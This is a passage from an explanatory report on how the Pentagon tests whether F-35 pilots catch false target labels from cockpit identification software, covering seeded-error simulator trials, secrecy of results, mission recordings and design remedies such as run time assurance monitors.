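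Testers flew the simulator missions in September 2023 with software version 30R02, although squadrons had received 30R07 in May 2022. DOT&E accepted the difference because engineers had added few capabilities in between. But in a test of pilots, a small change in how the display shows uncertainty could affect the results more than a new weapon would.

DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2025 that the programme had planned three iterations of the next version, 30R08, but needed at least thirteen. The simulator was expected to be accredited for that version in fiscal year 2027, about five years after the software's first test flight. In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E had already criticised the programme for giving units "insufficiently tested" software.

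Testers could use a small set of seeded errors to check routine updates, since repeating the full trial after every update would be impractical. They could repeat the full trial when an update changes the display, the way the software identifies contacts, or the software's error rate. Even an improvement can justify a new trial, because pilots may check the software's recommendations less once it is more reliable.

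The directive already requires further testing after changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but it doesn't specify whether those features include the pilot's ability to catch a wrong label. If the Pentagon counts the pilot as a safeguard against misidentification, it would be reasonable to test that ability as well as the software.

#### The results will be secret

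The main F-35 test report was classified, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2024. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* adds that the armed services committees of Congress had only brief access to it. There is good reason to keep detailed results secret, because an enemy who knew which false labels pilots tend to accept could try to produce them. Secrecy also protects the test, because pilots who had read the list of planted errors would know what to look for.

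The Pentagon could still publish the pass marks, the numbers of pilots and seeded errors, and whether the pilots passed. Outsiders could then tell a trial with 59 crews from one with a single expert. They would have to trust the testers' claim that the errors were realistic, unless an independent group with security clearance chose some of the errors.

### Cockpit recordings from real missions

Recordings from real flights can add to the evidence from the simulator. The F-35's removable memory device can hold recordings of the cockpit displays, and testers took still images from these recordings to judge the quality of the aircraft's reconnaissance pictures. Test aircraft also carried a pod that recorded sensor data, threat warnings and messages to the weapons.

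The F-35's testers appear to have used display records to reconstruct individual simulated fights. Captions that the Pentagon left visible in DOT&E's report refer to one pilot's display at the start of an engagement and to the moment when that pilot marked an aircraft as the next target.

After a real launch, similar records could show more reliably than the pilot's memory when the symbol turned red, what other information was on the screen, whether the pilot called the controller and how many seconds passed before release. If the screen showed an unanswered warning, the pilot had a chance to catch the error. If it showed only a steady red diamond, investigators would know to look at the sensors and the library.

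Investigators can't tell from a recording what the pilot would have done with a different label, but they could look for evidence by replaying the mission in a simulator to other pilots who don't know how it ended. Some would see the red diamond and others a yellow square. If nearly all of the first group fire and few of the second do, the label was probably the main influence on their decisions. That would be evidence about how comparable pilots respond to the label, but it wouldn't prove why the original pilot fired.

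Recordings of refusals are just as valuable. Inquiries seldom cover refusals, so analysts would have to search routine recordings for cases in which a pilot rejected a false label. They could then estimate how often pilots catch real errors. The estimate might be too high, because an aircraft that a pilot spares can land and turn out to be an airliner, whereas one shot down over enemy territory may never be identified.

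Analysts can detect such errors only if they know what the contact really was and have a recording that includes the separate sensor data. A video of the display alone would show the software's conclusion but not the evidence that might contradict it. The directive makes DOT&E responsible for standards on collecting data after a weapon enters service, so DOT&E could require squadrons to keep both the video and the sensor data.

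### What to change after a failed test

The right remedy depends on how the pilots failed. If the evidence was on the screen and they didn't look at it, engineers could make conflicts between sensors more prominent, and squadrons could train pilots on the software's actual mistakes. Hobbs and Li describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of humans and computers. The winning team had practised with its programs enough to recognise their weaknesses, and it used three computers that each gave a separate recommendation. It had neither a grandmaster nor the most advanced program.

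If pilots looked for evidence but ran out of time, the software could flag doubtful contacts earlier, or commanders could require pilots to start checking from farther away. If neither is possible, Hobbs and Li's account suggests the human's role is closer to supervision than approval. The force would then have to rely more on the software's reliability and on limits to where pilots may use it.

More training won't help if the cockpit contained no evidence of the error. Engineers then have to correct the library, add a source of information or keep the contact yellow until independent evidence confirms the label. They could also use an approach that Hobbs and Li call run time assurance, in which a simple program checks the output of a more complex system and steps in when that output would break a safety rule. In an F-35, the program might withhold the red diamond from any contact following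 a civil air route at an airliner's speed and height.

An enemy could exploit the monitor by flying the same route to keep its symbol yellow. If the monitor withheld the red diamond from too many real fighters, pilots would learn to ignore it or ask to have it switched off. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system faced a similar problem and ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. For identification, engineers and commanders would have to agree on how many delayed shots at real enemies they would accept to avoid one attack on an airliner.

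After any of these changes, the testers should repeat the trial with new errors and, if possible, new pilots. If they reused the old errors, a good score might mean only that the engineers had fixed those particular faults or that the pilots remembered them.
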